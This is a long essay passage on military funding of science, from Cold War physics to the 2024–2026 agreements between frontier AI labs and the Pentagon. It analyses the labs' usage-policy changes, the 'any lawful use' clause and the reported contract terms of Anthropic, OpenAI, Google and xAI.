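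Many physicists were largely free to choose their own problems, though this depended on the agency. Wang found that Stanford's accelerator group privately preferred the Navy to the Atomic Energy Commission, which scientists accused of micromanagement. The cosmologist James Peebles studied under Robert Dicke, whose Princeton group tested theories of gravity. In *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), Peebles recalls that military agencies paid for this kind of curiosity-driven work without steering it, although that later changed. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* quotes Noam Chomsky, who worked at MIT, as saying that the military "didn't care what you were doing".

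This testimony is good evidence that officers did not supervise individual researchers, but much weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because it comes from people whose proposals succeeded. Device work could also raise basic questions. The historian Joan Bromberg, cited in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, found that researchers in quantum optics pursued fundamental physics, including the foundations of quantum mechanics, together with devices.

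Most campus physics was still published openly, while secrecy was concentrated in particular laboratories and contracts. The same person could do both open and secret research. The historian Benjamin Wilson traced nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the behavior of materials, to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. According to Physics Today, the field's founders did both kinds of research. Someone who read only the journals would have missed part of the reason the field grew.

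Researchers had almost no control over how their work was used. Once a physicist had published a result or delivered a device, the military could use it as it liked. Some scientists tried to influence policy instead. *Containing science* describes how Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner tried to restrain the arms race from within the government, while Linus Pauling and Carl Sagan appealed to the public. But advisers have influence only while officials want their advice. Holbrow writes that civilian scientists lost influence in the 1960s, when defense agencies built up their own expertise and politicians grew less willing to accept technical limits on policy.

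*Power to refuse or leave.* Physicists remained free to refuse military work or leave it, and some did so openly. The sociologist Kelly Moore's *Disrupting Science* describes pacifist scientists who formed a Society for Social Responsibility in Science and urged colleagues to renounce all research that might contribute to war. But when defense agencies supply 98 percent of a field's academic research money, a scientist who refuses it may have to give up research.

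Anticommunist politics also made this freedom less secure. *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War* (Kaiser 2007) counts more than a dozen cases against theoretical physicists between 1948 and 1954, all connected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. One of the physicists, David Bohm, refused to answer a congressional committee's questions, lost his position at Princeton and moved to Brazil. The authorities pursued these physicists for their suspected politics, not for declining contracts. The cases may still have made others cautious, although *Science and exile* leaves open whether the political climate kept Americans from discussing Bohm's unorthodox version of quantum mechanics.

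Refusing was also harder when jobs were scarce. In 1963 the American Institute of Physics had 449 students registered with its placement service and 514 jobs on offer. In 1971 it had 1,053 students and 53 jobs. A young physicist with scruples about weapons could refuse far more easily in 1963, when few people were protesting, than in 1971.

### What the protests of 1969 changed

On March 4, 1969, students and faculty at MIT stopped work for a day to protest the military use of science. Like the people who later protested inside AI companies, they had skills their institution needed. *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in Post-War Italy's Cultural Context* (2020) recounts that protesters also entered meetings of the American Physical Society and boycotted talks by members of JASON, a group of scientists who advised the government on military questions.

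Their main target at MIT was the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. At Stanford, students occupied an electronics laboratory that did classified work. They also objected to the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization that belonged to the university and worked on projects connected to the Vietnam War.

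Both universities responded by separating from the organizations. Stanford gave up the Research Institute in 1970. MIT renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and made it independent in 1973. But the Draper Laboratory went on to design guidance for the Navy's Trident missiles, and the Research Institute continued to take Pentagon contracts. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, which still does military research.

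Divestment did change conditions on campus. Stanford ended classified research there, and both universities could now say that they did not run the organizations the protesters objected to. But divestment gave researchers no control over how their work was used, and it removed a possible source of that control, since a university that owned a laboratory could in principle forbid certain projects. Many of the Stanford protesters had understood this and wanted the university to keep the Research Institute under tighter control and stop its war research, but the trustees let it go.

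*Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, from the activist magazine Science for the People, reported that military funding for basic research fell by nearly half from its peak in 1965–66 to the mid-1970s, then began to grow by about 8 percent a year. The decline started before the protests, so they cannot be its only cause. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from supporting research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The amendment made science less dependent on the military, but it most affected the funding that had come with the fewest restrictions. Researchers who still wanted Pentagon money had to show that their work had a military purpose.

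### How the Pentagon recruits AI researchers

The Pentagon publishes its calls for proposals from university researchers, so others can study what it asks of them. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 calls from a federal grants database. They kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then the 7,187 documents in PDF format, which date from late 2007 to late 2023.

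The researchers built a search engine for these documents and grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programs from year to year. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text by which words tend to occur together. They used these tools to decide what to read, and based their findings on close reading. They concentrated on three long-running basic research programs and on calls from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that mentioned AI and its use on the battlefield.

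They found that calls for "basic" research often asked for military relevance. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but requires a connection to long-term national security needs. The fellowship also aims to train students for the defense workforce, which is close to Mukerji's idea of a reserve. An Army call for work on laser-based remote sensing mentions targeting for field artillery. To improve their chances, applicants have to think about their problem as the Pentagon would, though the word "basic" lets them regard the work as unconnected to killing.

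Many calls also follow a pattern that Widder and colleagues name "one small problem". The funder praises a method, notes that it fails under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the failure. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder credited reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) with "dramatic success" at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems. A researcher who answers such a call may be pursuing a question that already interests the whole field, but the military sets the conditions under which the method has to work.

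Academics also influenced the calls, where new techniques tended to appear shortly after they became prominent in academia. In 2017 and 2018 some calls criticized deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models, for its "crippling fragility", and several ruled it out. By 2024 the fellowship's call mentioned AI under applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. Its neuroscience topic had earlier covered connections between brains and machines to help people recover from brain injuries, but in later versions the aim was to link soldiers with AI systems. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment". It supports both sides of the older dispute, because researchers help set the agenda, as Kevles would expect, and the funder selects the parts of it that serve military ends, as Forman would expect.

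The funding calls show what officials hoped to get, but not who applied, who won or whether anyone changed their research plans. To find out whether the funding changed those plans, one would need to compare the later work of successful and unsuccessful applicants. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative. They openly criticize military research, though one of them acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work.

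Carnegie Mellon University, where he works, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense. By default it requires that researchers be free to publish the work this money funds, but it allows restricted work in semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic departments. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) predict that AI's military value will lead to more censorship of civilian research, and they urge universities to declare how much overlap with military work they will accept. Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists have set one such limit by separating weapons research from non-weapons research. They classify work on Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

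## What labs and governments give each other

When the Pentagon funds university research on AI, officials and academics influence each other and both get something they want. In *Wissenschaft und Politik* ("Science and Politics"), the historian Mitchell Ash (2010) treats such exchanges as normal in the twentieth century. He describes science and politics as "resources for one another", a phrase he used as the title of a 2002 essay.

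Ash offered this as an alternative to an older ideal in which science seeks truth, politics exercises power, and a scientist who works for an army has betrayed science. He still treats science and politics as distinct activities, rather than reducing science to politics, and looks at what they exchange. Professors fight over power in faculty meetings, but he doubts that these fights belong in the same category as conflicts between states.

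The resources that labs and governments give each other include money, ideas, equipment, institutions and rhetoric. Ash's *Ressourcenaustausche* ("Exchanges of Resources", 2015), a study of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society and its successor, groups resources into personnel; institutional resources such as money, buildings and research methods; and ideological attributions, meaning the political significance that people attach to science. Ash also includes, less prominently, reflection on one's own past or the avoidance of it. In the early 1920s, for example, the Society's institute directors reminded officials of their services in the First World War to regain influence, without reconsidering their part in the war.

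A physics institute founded in Petrograd in 1921 shows how these resources combine. The Soviet education commissariat gave the physicist A. F. Joffe permission for it, but no money or equipment. A contact in another agency helped him collect electrical apparatus, and because the state controlled the city's museums and scientific institutions, he also got laboratory supplies and even office furniture from the Winter Palace. When Joffe applied for support for research on crystals, he offered the new government evidence that its institutions worked, writing that solving the basic problems of this research would be the best proof of the vitality of the research institutes that Soviet power had created.

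Scientists can use politicians as readily as politicians use them. Ash wrote in his 2002 essay that the initiative had come far more often from the scientists. Hachtmann (2008) quotes the essay at length in *Wissenschaftsgeschichte in der ersten Hälfte des 20. Jahrhunderts* ("History of Science in the First Half of the 20th Century"). Mehrtens had already described a similar trade in which, as Walker quotes him, scientific disciplines exchange "knowledge products plus political loyalty" for material resources and social legitimacy.

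Labs and governments also negotiate autonomy. Ash wants historians to ask who obtained it, from whom, for what purpose and at whose expense. Under Nazism, scientists could argue that more independence would help them serve the regime better. A government may therefore give a lab freedom to run its own affairs as part of the exchange.

### What would not count as a resource?

The historian Arne Schirrmacher raised this question in a review of the 2002 essay. Ash called it a fair one and replied that it can be settled only case by case, because what people count as science and as politics keeps changing. This leaves historians to examine the evidence, but Ash gives them no rule for concluding that no exchange took place, and his list of types varies from one essay to the next. Someone determined to find an exchange between a scientist and a minister can always name something one gave the other.

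A stricter definition would count something as a resource only if there is evidence that one side asked for it, changed its conduct to get it or was worse off without it. After the revolution of 1918, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's governing bodies argued over the society's imperial name and voted twice to keep it, so they evidently valued it. But the votes are not evidence that the name brought them anything from the new republic.

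Under this rule, some important events fall outside the thesis. Ash reports that more than 2,500 scientists and scholars lost their posts in the German Reich between 1933 and 1940. The regime purged the civil service knowing that research would suffer, and it was not bargaining with the people it dismissed. Ash also cites the Iraq War as a case where politicians thought they could do almost without science and looked for suitable justifications after deciding what to do.

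The thesis does not have to fit every case, as long as the people using it are willing to report when they find no exchange. This matters for AI because labs and officials meet so often that almost any contact could be mistaken for one.

### Unequal partners

The word "exchange" suggests a market in which either side can walk away, but a state can draft people, prosecute them and change the law. A historian who calls its dealings with a laboratory mutual may therefore make a frightened party look willing. Ash does not claim the partners are equal. He compares them to two mismatched dancers on a slippery floor, clumsily trying to find a common rhythm.

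The image allows for inequality between the partners but doesn't measure it. One useful question, as with the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, is whether a partner could refuse and bear the consequences. Benefits that a state grants should also be counted separately from penalties that it threatens, because a lab that gives in to avoid a penalty has not received a resource, even if it signs a contract the same day.

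Ash's question about expense covers another kind of inequality, since the people who bear the burden of a bargain may have no part in making it. Auschwitz prisoners whose blood samples were sent to Kaiser Wilhelm scientists had no say in the arrangement between researchers and the state. People whose data an intelligence agency analyzes with a lab's model are also absent when the lab and the agency agree on terms, though their case is far less extreme.

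An AI lab can have the stronger position in a negotiation with the Pentagon over money and still be the weaker party in a dispute over what the government may do. The Pentagon is the only buyer of aircraft carriers and can largely dictate how it purchases them. Lauren Dailey, a former procurement specialist at its Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that in a place like Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer". The quotation comes from *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists investigation of how technology companies changed defense contracting. But although the Pentagon can't dictate a price there, it belongs to a government that can write the law or bar a supplier.

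### The exchange between AI labs and the US government

The table separates what the public record supports from what an observer would have to infer. In most rows, the benefit is well documented, but its link to anything given in return is much less certain.

| What changes hands | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| **To the labs** | | |
| Contracts | In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million each | That labs loosened their policies in order to win them |
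| Prestige | The Army swore in four technology executives with past or present posts at Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports | That military standing attracts other customers |
| Classified access | Eight companies agreed in 2026 to put their AI on classified networks | That what their staff learn there improves the labs' other products |
| Power and chips | In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster federal permits for large data centers | That this help was a return for defense work |
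| Protection from regulation | The White House tried to stop states from regulating AI | That it did so as part of a bargain with the labs |
| **To the government** | | |
| Models | More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months | That the models improved their decisions |
| Expertise | OpenAI keeps engineers with security clearances involved in its Pentagon work | That officials could not get equivalent advice elsewhere |
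| Early warning | Trump asked labs to give the government 30 days to review new models before release | That 30 days is enough time to act on what reviewers find |
| National standing | The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* | That the labs' success gives the United States more influence abroad |

The labs' own requests give some support to the entry on regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from the growing number of state bills, citing competition with China as a reason. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies were presenting too much regulation as a national security liability. The magazine also reported that nine AI firms with Pentagon ties had increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.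 Between 2022 and 2024, it found, the firms and their employees increased their contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent.

The magazine chose those nine firms because they had won recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had, so they are not a sample of frontier labs. The labs also did not all want the same thing. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic would have benefited from the ban along with everyone else, so this kind of protection can't be something each lab negotiated for itself.

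The help with electricity and chips also looks more like industrial policy than payment. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, and Trump promised to help the project get electricity. That October, OpenAI asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. The company plainly wanted these resources and asked for them, which satisfies the stricter rule on the lab's side. But the permitting order applies to any sufficiently large data center, whether or not its owner sells to the military.

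People who bring expertise to government often have an interest in its decisions. In the 1920s the Kaiser Wilhelm Society drew so many senior officials and industrialists onto its governing bodies that, in Hachtmann's phrase, which Ash repeats, it was negotiating with itself. Washington has similar overlaps, though they involve investors and defense-technology companies more than frontier labs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist with defense investments, had the order on 30-day reviews adjusted before he endorsed it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, helped write the Pentagon's AI ethics principles in 2019 and later chaired a national commission that urged more military spending on AI, while his fund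 invested in AI startups.

Overlapping roles make it hard to say who gave what to whom, because the same person may both supply the advice and benefit from it. They do not prove that anyone made a decision for private gain.

National standing has the longest history of any entry in the table. Five days after the revolution of November 1918, Planck told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that no enemy had taken away German science's position in the world. He offered a defeated country something to be proud of, and the Society later came to depend much more on state money. An AI lab makes a comparable offer, with almost no effort or money, when it describes its models as American leadership.

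### What the Pentagon's awards were worth

The Pentagon announced an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. It wanted prototypes of frontier AI for national security work, including combat and office tasks. Each company could receive up to $200 million, though news reports often described the awards as $200 million contracts. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing and expected the work to finish in July 2026. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement.

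Spread evenly over two years, the full $200 million would come to $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. At that rate, the award would have supplied at most about 1.8 percent of revenue in the 2025 quarter and 0.15 percent in the 2026 quarter. Even if the Pentagon had paid the entire ceiling in a single quarter, those shares would have been about 14 percent and just over 1 percent.

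This leaves out some of what Anthropic could earn from the government, since agencies also bought Claude through Palantir, Amazon and other contractors. The proportion also varies by lab. Bloomberg reported xAI revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025. If xAI's award also ran for two years and paid out in full, the payments would have averaged almost a quarter of that amount every three months.

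The agreements were "other transactions", which are exempt from the standard contracting rules and let the parties negotiate even the rights to data and inventions. Since 2016, Congress has let the Pentagon move a successful prototype developed under one straight into production. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that if the Pentagon chose the prototype competitively, the company doesn't have to compete again for the larger contract. So the main value of a $200 million prototype agreement may be the chance of a larger production contract.

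Outsiders have trouble checking how often that happens. The Pentagon's use of these agreements grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. The agreements do not appear in the public database of government contracts, and federal auditors found in September 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a good record of them.

Still, a frontier lab would need a very large follow-on contract for the military to become one of its main sources of income. Palantir, which has pursued defense work since its early years, has received at least $1.4 billion from the Defense Department since 2008. Anthropic took in as much from all its customers in three months of 2025. The revenue Amodei said Anthropic gave up by cutting off Chinese-linked firms also exceeds the maximum value of its Pentagon award.

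If money is not the main tie, the threat to cancel a contract is weak. Unlike an American academic physicist in the 1950s, a lab with Anthropic's revenue can lose its Pentagon money and keep working. To change such a lab's behavior, an administration has to use something other than the Pentagon's budget, such as the government's power over what other contractors may buy.

A lab that drops a safety commitment to get a small contract probably expects more than the contract. It may hope for larger sales later, for goodwill when officials write rules on chips or data centers, or for a voice in how the military uses AI. Its leaders may also believe that the work is right. The revenue figures don't show which of these motives matter, but they make it unlikely that the largest labs act simply because they depend on military money.

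### Who moved first in 2024 and 2025

Within thirteen months, four companies either opened their models to military or intelligence work or removed a ban on it. None was under a public threat at the time, and all the changes came before the Pentagon's 2025 awards.

OpenAI was the first to loosen its rules on military use. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. Two days later, The Intercept reported that the company had deleted the phrase but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer, more universal rules and that some national security uses fit its mission, such as its work with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software. Anna Makanju, a vice president, added that many people had read the old wording as a ban on projects the company thought worthwhile.

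DARPA had announced its cybersecurity contest in August 2023, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as partners, before OpenAI rewrote its policy. This makes it harder to say whether the state or the company moved first. But OpenAI could have helped secure open-source software without lifting its ban on other military uses.

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including warning of possible military action in time for diplomats to try to prevent it. It still prohibited using Claude for weapons design, censorship or disinformation. On November 7 it joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies on a network cleared for secret material. It said this would help officials analyze large amounts of data and bring "responsible AI" into classified work. Amodei had argued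 more broadly in an essay that October that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority over its adversaries.

Three days before the Palantir announcement, Meta said that US defense and security agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, despite license terms that forbade military use. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that America and the democratic world would benefit if American open models outdid China's. Reuters had reported on November 1 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta gives Llama away, so it had little to gain in direct sales. It did have a reputation to repair in Washington, though Clegg did not give that as a reason.

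Google made the last of these changes on February 4, 2025, when it removed a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had written the list in 2018, after employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights".

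OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in October 2024, with "fairness" in place of "equality". Ash would class this language as a rhetorical resource, and he observes that scientific resources are politically multivalent, meaning that very different governments can use them. The defense of democracy is just as adaptable. Google's executives used it to explain why the company had removed a pledge on weapons and surveillance, and a year later Amodei appealed to democratic values when he refused to drop two prohibitions.

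That doesn't make the reasons insincere. Hachtmann accepts Ash's account but objects that focusing heavily on resources can hide conviction. Many German scientists calculated their advantage and were also fervent nationalists. One way to judge a stated conviction is to look for times when acting on it meant losing something. Anthropic's loss of Chinese-linked customers is such a case, if Amodei's figures are right. A lab loses much less by removing a restriction, though doing so angers some employees and some of the public.

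The Pentagon's award to OpenAI came 17 months after OpenAI changed its policy, and Google's came five months after Google dropped its pledge. On their own, these dates fit self-mobilization better than obedience to an order. But the evidence is weaker than the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's letters, because nobody outside these companies has seen what officials asked for in private. In October 2024, two weeks before the announcements from Meta and Anthropic, President Biden signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make more use of frontier AI. The memorandum can't explain Anthropic's decision to relax its policy, which came months earlier, though it may have affected the timing of the later decisions.

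Over the decade to 2024, the government and technology companies each made themselves easier for the other to deal with. The government moved first. Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford in 2015 to ask for Silicon Valley's help and announced the new office where Dailey worked, which then adapted the Pentagon's buying methods to companies that disliked its usual ones. Google joined and left Maven before its rivals had any models worth selling to the military. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also describes years of pressure from Palantir executives and investors for faster contracts and fewer rules.

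The companies were also watching one another. After OpenAI dropped its ban without losing many customers, competitors had a harder time arguing that such a ban was commercially necessary. That is an inference from the order of events, but it would help explain why four companies with different products and owners changed course so close together.

### Mistral and DeepSeek

The French company Mistral received help with regulation before it signed its best-known defense agreements. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the European Union's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The French government argued that strict rules would hold back European competitors to the American labs.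 The final law still included obligations for these models, so Mistral got only part of what it wanted.

In February 2025 Mistral announced it would develop AI for defense systems with Helsing, a German military technology company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that leadership in AI was key to Europe asserting itself as a geopolitical power, which he said it had to do. That month, President Emmanuel Macron urged the French on television to download Mistral's chatbot rather than ChatGPT. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gave its services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. France got a supplier that Washington could not cut off, and Macron's endorsement gave Mistral publicity that a company of its size could hardly have bought. No public document shows that France's help in 2023 was given in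 exchange for the later defense work.

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, is harder to judge. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and another with President Xi Jinping four weeks later. In June, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and the official published no proof. Reuters later found mentions of DeepSeek in a dozen procurement notices from the Chinese military. But anyone can download the company's models, so the notices show that the military wanted them, not that Liang offered them.

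It is even harder to know whether labs can refuse government requests in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work, and there is no public case of DeepSeek turning a request down. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether any cooperation is willing or coerced.

Liang said in a 2024 interview that the American ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. Beijing could offer Chinese chips, but by using them DeepSeek would also be helping the government do without foreign suppliers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. The training runs failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late.

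## What the military contracts allow and forbid

The American labs loosened their own rules on military use in 2024 and early 2025, when none of them was under a public threat. In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded more than the labs had offered. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), that gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services.

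A lab can forbid some lawful uses of a model it sells, unless the contract has an all-lawful-uses clause, which leaves only legal limits. Congress can change those limits, and the Pentagon can change some of them itself, because many of the rules on weapons and intelligence are department policy.

### Why the Pentagon wanted the clause

Hegseth gave few reasons for the clause. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He put this next to an order to avoid models with ideological "tuning", under a heading that dismissed "utopian idealism". Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that could waive any requirement not found in a statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks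 of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may not do what people intend. To an official who puts speed first, a vendor's usage policy is another possible cause of delay.

President Trump gave a different reason in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The appeals court later took seriously the same worry, that models could shut down in mid-operation. Trump also left commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that this keeps accountability inside the military chain of command and away from outside regulators.

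The change removed the vendors' limits and also lowered the standard that AI must meet. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would now have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, instead of a special, higher one. In letters his office released in March, Senator Mark Warner complained that the strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance and disregarded legal oversight. This matters for the clause because the protection offered by a contract that permits everything lawful depends on who checks what is lawful. Hegseth's memorandum has much more on removing checks than on performing them.

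### What outsiders can read

OpenAI has published several paragraphs of its agreement. Anthropic and xAI have published none of their contract language. Google's terms are known through press reports, the first of which relied on one anonymous source.

Some official paperwork is also public. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the July 2025 awards and their later amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four labs' agreements provide for the company and the department to exchange information. Of the released contracts, only OpenAI's covers work on classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

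Any comparison of these contracts relies on paragraphs that OpenAI chose to publish and on leaks and paraphrases of the other companies' terms. OpenAI's contract may look more carefully drafted than Google's partly because more of it is visible.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the AI blogger thezvi, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's 2025 contract, based on public statements and private sources. By this account, the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The contract had no clause permitting all lawful uses.

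Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a special version of its model that could refuse requests. Separate classifiers could also block a request or flag it for review, and Anthropic engineers working with the military could monitor queries. The blogger could not establish whether the contract guaranteed these controls or the department only tolerated them. He strongly favors Anthropic in the dispute, so his account needs some caution, though he is open about what he does not know.

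The department asked to renegotiate, and Anthropic was willing to loosen some restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described one disputed clause, in which the department would ensure human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the system, "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought that phrase would let the department decide that oversight was not appropriate in a given case.

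The other sticking point was the analysis of large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Anthropic would not agree to it, though late in the talks it offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on wiretaps and similar collection for intelligence purposes. According to thezvi, the department insisted on the data analysis but was prepared to give up most uses of "as appropriate". If that is right, the two sides had come close to agreement on weapons while arguing in public about killer robots and the authority of the state, but failed to agree on a practice that is currently legal.

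### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27 after about three days of negotiation, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted was too quick. The contract permits all lawful purposes, subject to "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and adds further limits.

The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is narrower than the red line OpenAI announced in the same post. The red line rules out using the company's technology to direct such weapons. The contract bars the department from using the system to "independently direct" them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this limit does not apply where no such rule exists. The original limit on surveillance is similarly qualified. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with"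 a list of existing laws and orders, which suggests that monitoring within those laws is acceptable.

On March 2 the company announced two more sentences. One bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, again consistent with applicable laws. In the other, the department "understands" this restriction to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

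The second sentence appears to forbid something the law allows, so OpenAI's contract no longer permits every lawful use. This is awkward for the Pentagon's public position that a company cannot restrict lawful uses. The department had told Anthropic the same thing, yet within days it accepted OpenAI's restriction on the practice that had reportedly ended the talks with Anthropic. Either the difference in wording between the two companies' terms matters a great deal, or the department was objecting partly to Anthropic itself.

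### Google and xAI

Google's agreement became public in April 2026. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, which summarized a report in The Information, described it as permitting "any lawful government purpose" without Anthropic's exceptions. Later accounts reported that the agreement also has a sentence about surveillance and weapons. As The Next Web quoted it, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or weapons that operate autonomously, and the sentence counts choosing targets as part of the latter. It ends with a qualification, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

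Other reported terms leave that sentence with little force. Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google, and it has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This reply repeats the contract's sentence but doesn't address whether anyone can enforce it.

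Google can still decide which projects to join. In February, after an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. But under the reported terms, Google has little say over how the department uses a general-purpose model after the sale.

Less is known about xAI's deal. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to "any lawful purpose" on classified networks before Google did, and The Next Web described the deal as having no apparent restrictions. It may have none, or they may not have leaked. The same uncertainty applies to the suppliers that are not frontier labs. By May 1 the department had also signed Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI for classified work, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), a summary of a Wall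 Street Journal report.

The table compares the four labs' terms. The column for Anthropic describes the 2025 contract, before the department excluded the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Secondhand accounts | Excerpts published by the company | Phrases quoted in the press | Press accounts of the general terms |
| Prohibition or statement of intent? | Prohibition | Prohibition, mostly tied to existing law | Statement of intent | No limit known beyond the law |
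| Who interprets it? | Unknown, since the definitions are secret | The department, though OpenAI designs its own filters | Probably the department | Probably the department |
| Who can see a breach? | Anthropic's engineers and classifiers, in part | OpenAI's cleared staff and classifiers, in part | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who can stop the use? | Anthropic, though its contractual right to do so is unclear | OpenAI, by its own account | The department | Unknown |
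| What if law or policy changes? | The prohibitions stay | OpenAI expects today's rules to stay, which critics dispute | Lawful uses probably change with the law | Lawful uses probably change with the law |

Interpretation matters most for OpenAI, because so much of its contract defines limits by referring to other rules. Lawfare argued that this shifts interpretation to the Pentagon and leaves enforcement dependent on authorities the government controls. A lab can dispute the department's reading of a surveillance statute, but the department has the intelligence lawyers, the classified opinions and the facts of the operation.

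A lab also sees only part of how its model is used. Its classifiers can examine a request and the model's answer, but they may be unable to detect where a set of records came from or what an officer did with the result. Congress could ask the lab what it saw, but an executive order of November 20, 2026 makes that harder. According to a client alert listed with Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), all federal contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold any communications that the White House or the agency decides are covered by executive privilege. A department that may have broken a contract term would therefore learn of the inquiry at once and could keep some of the evidence from Congress.

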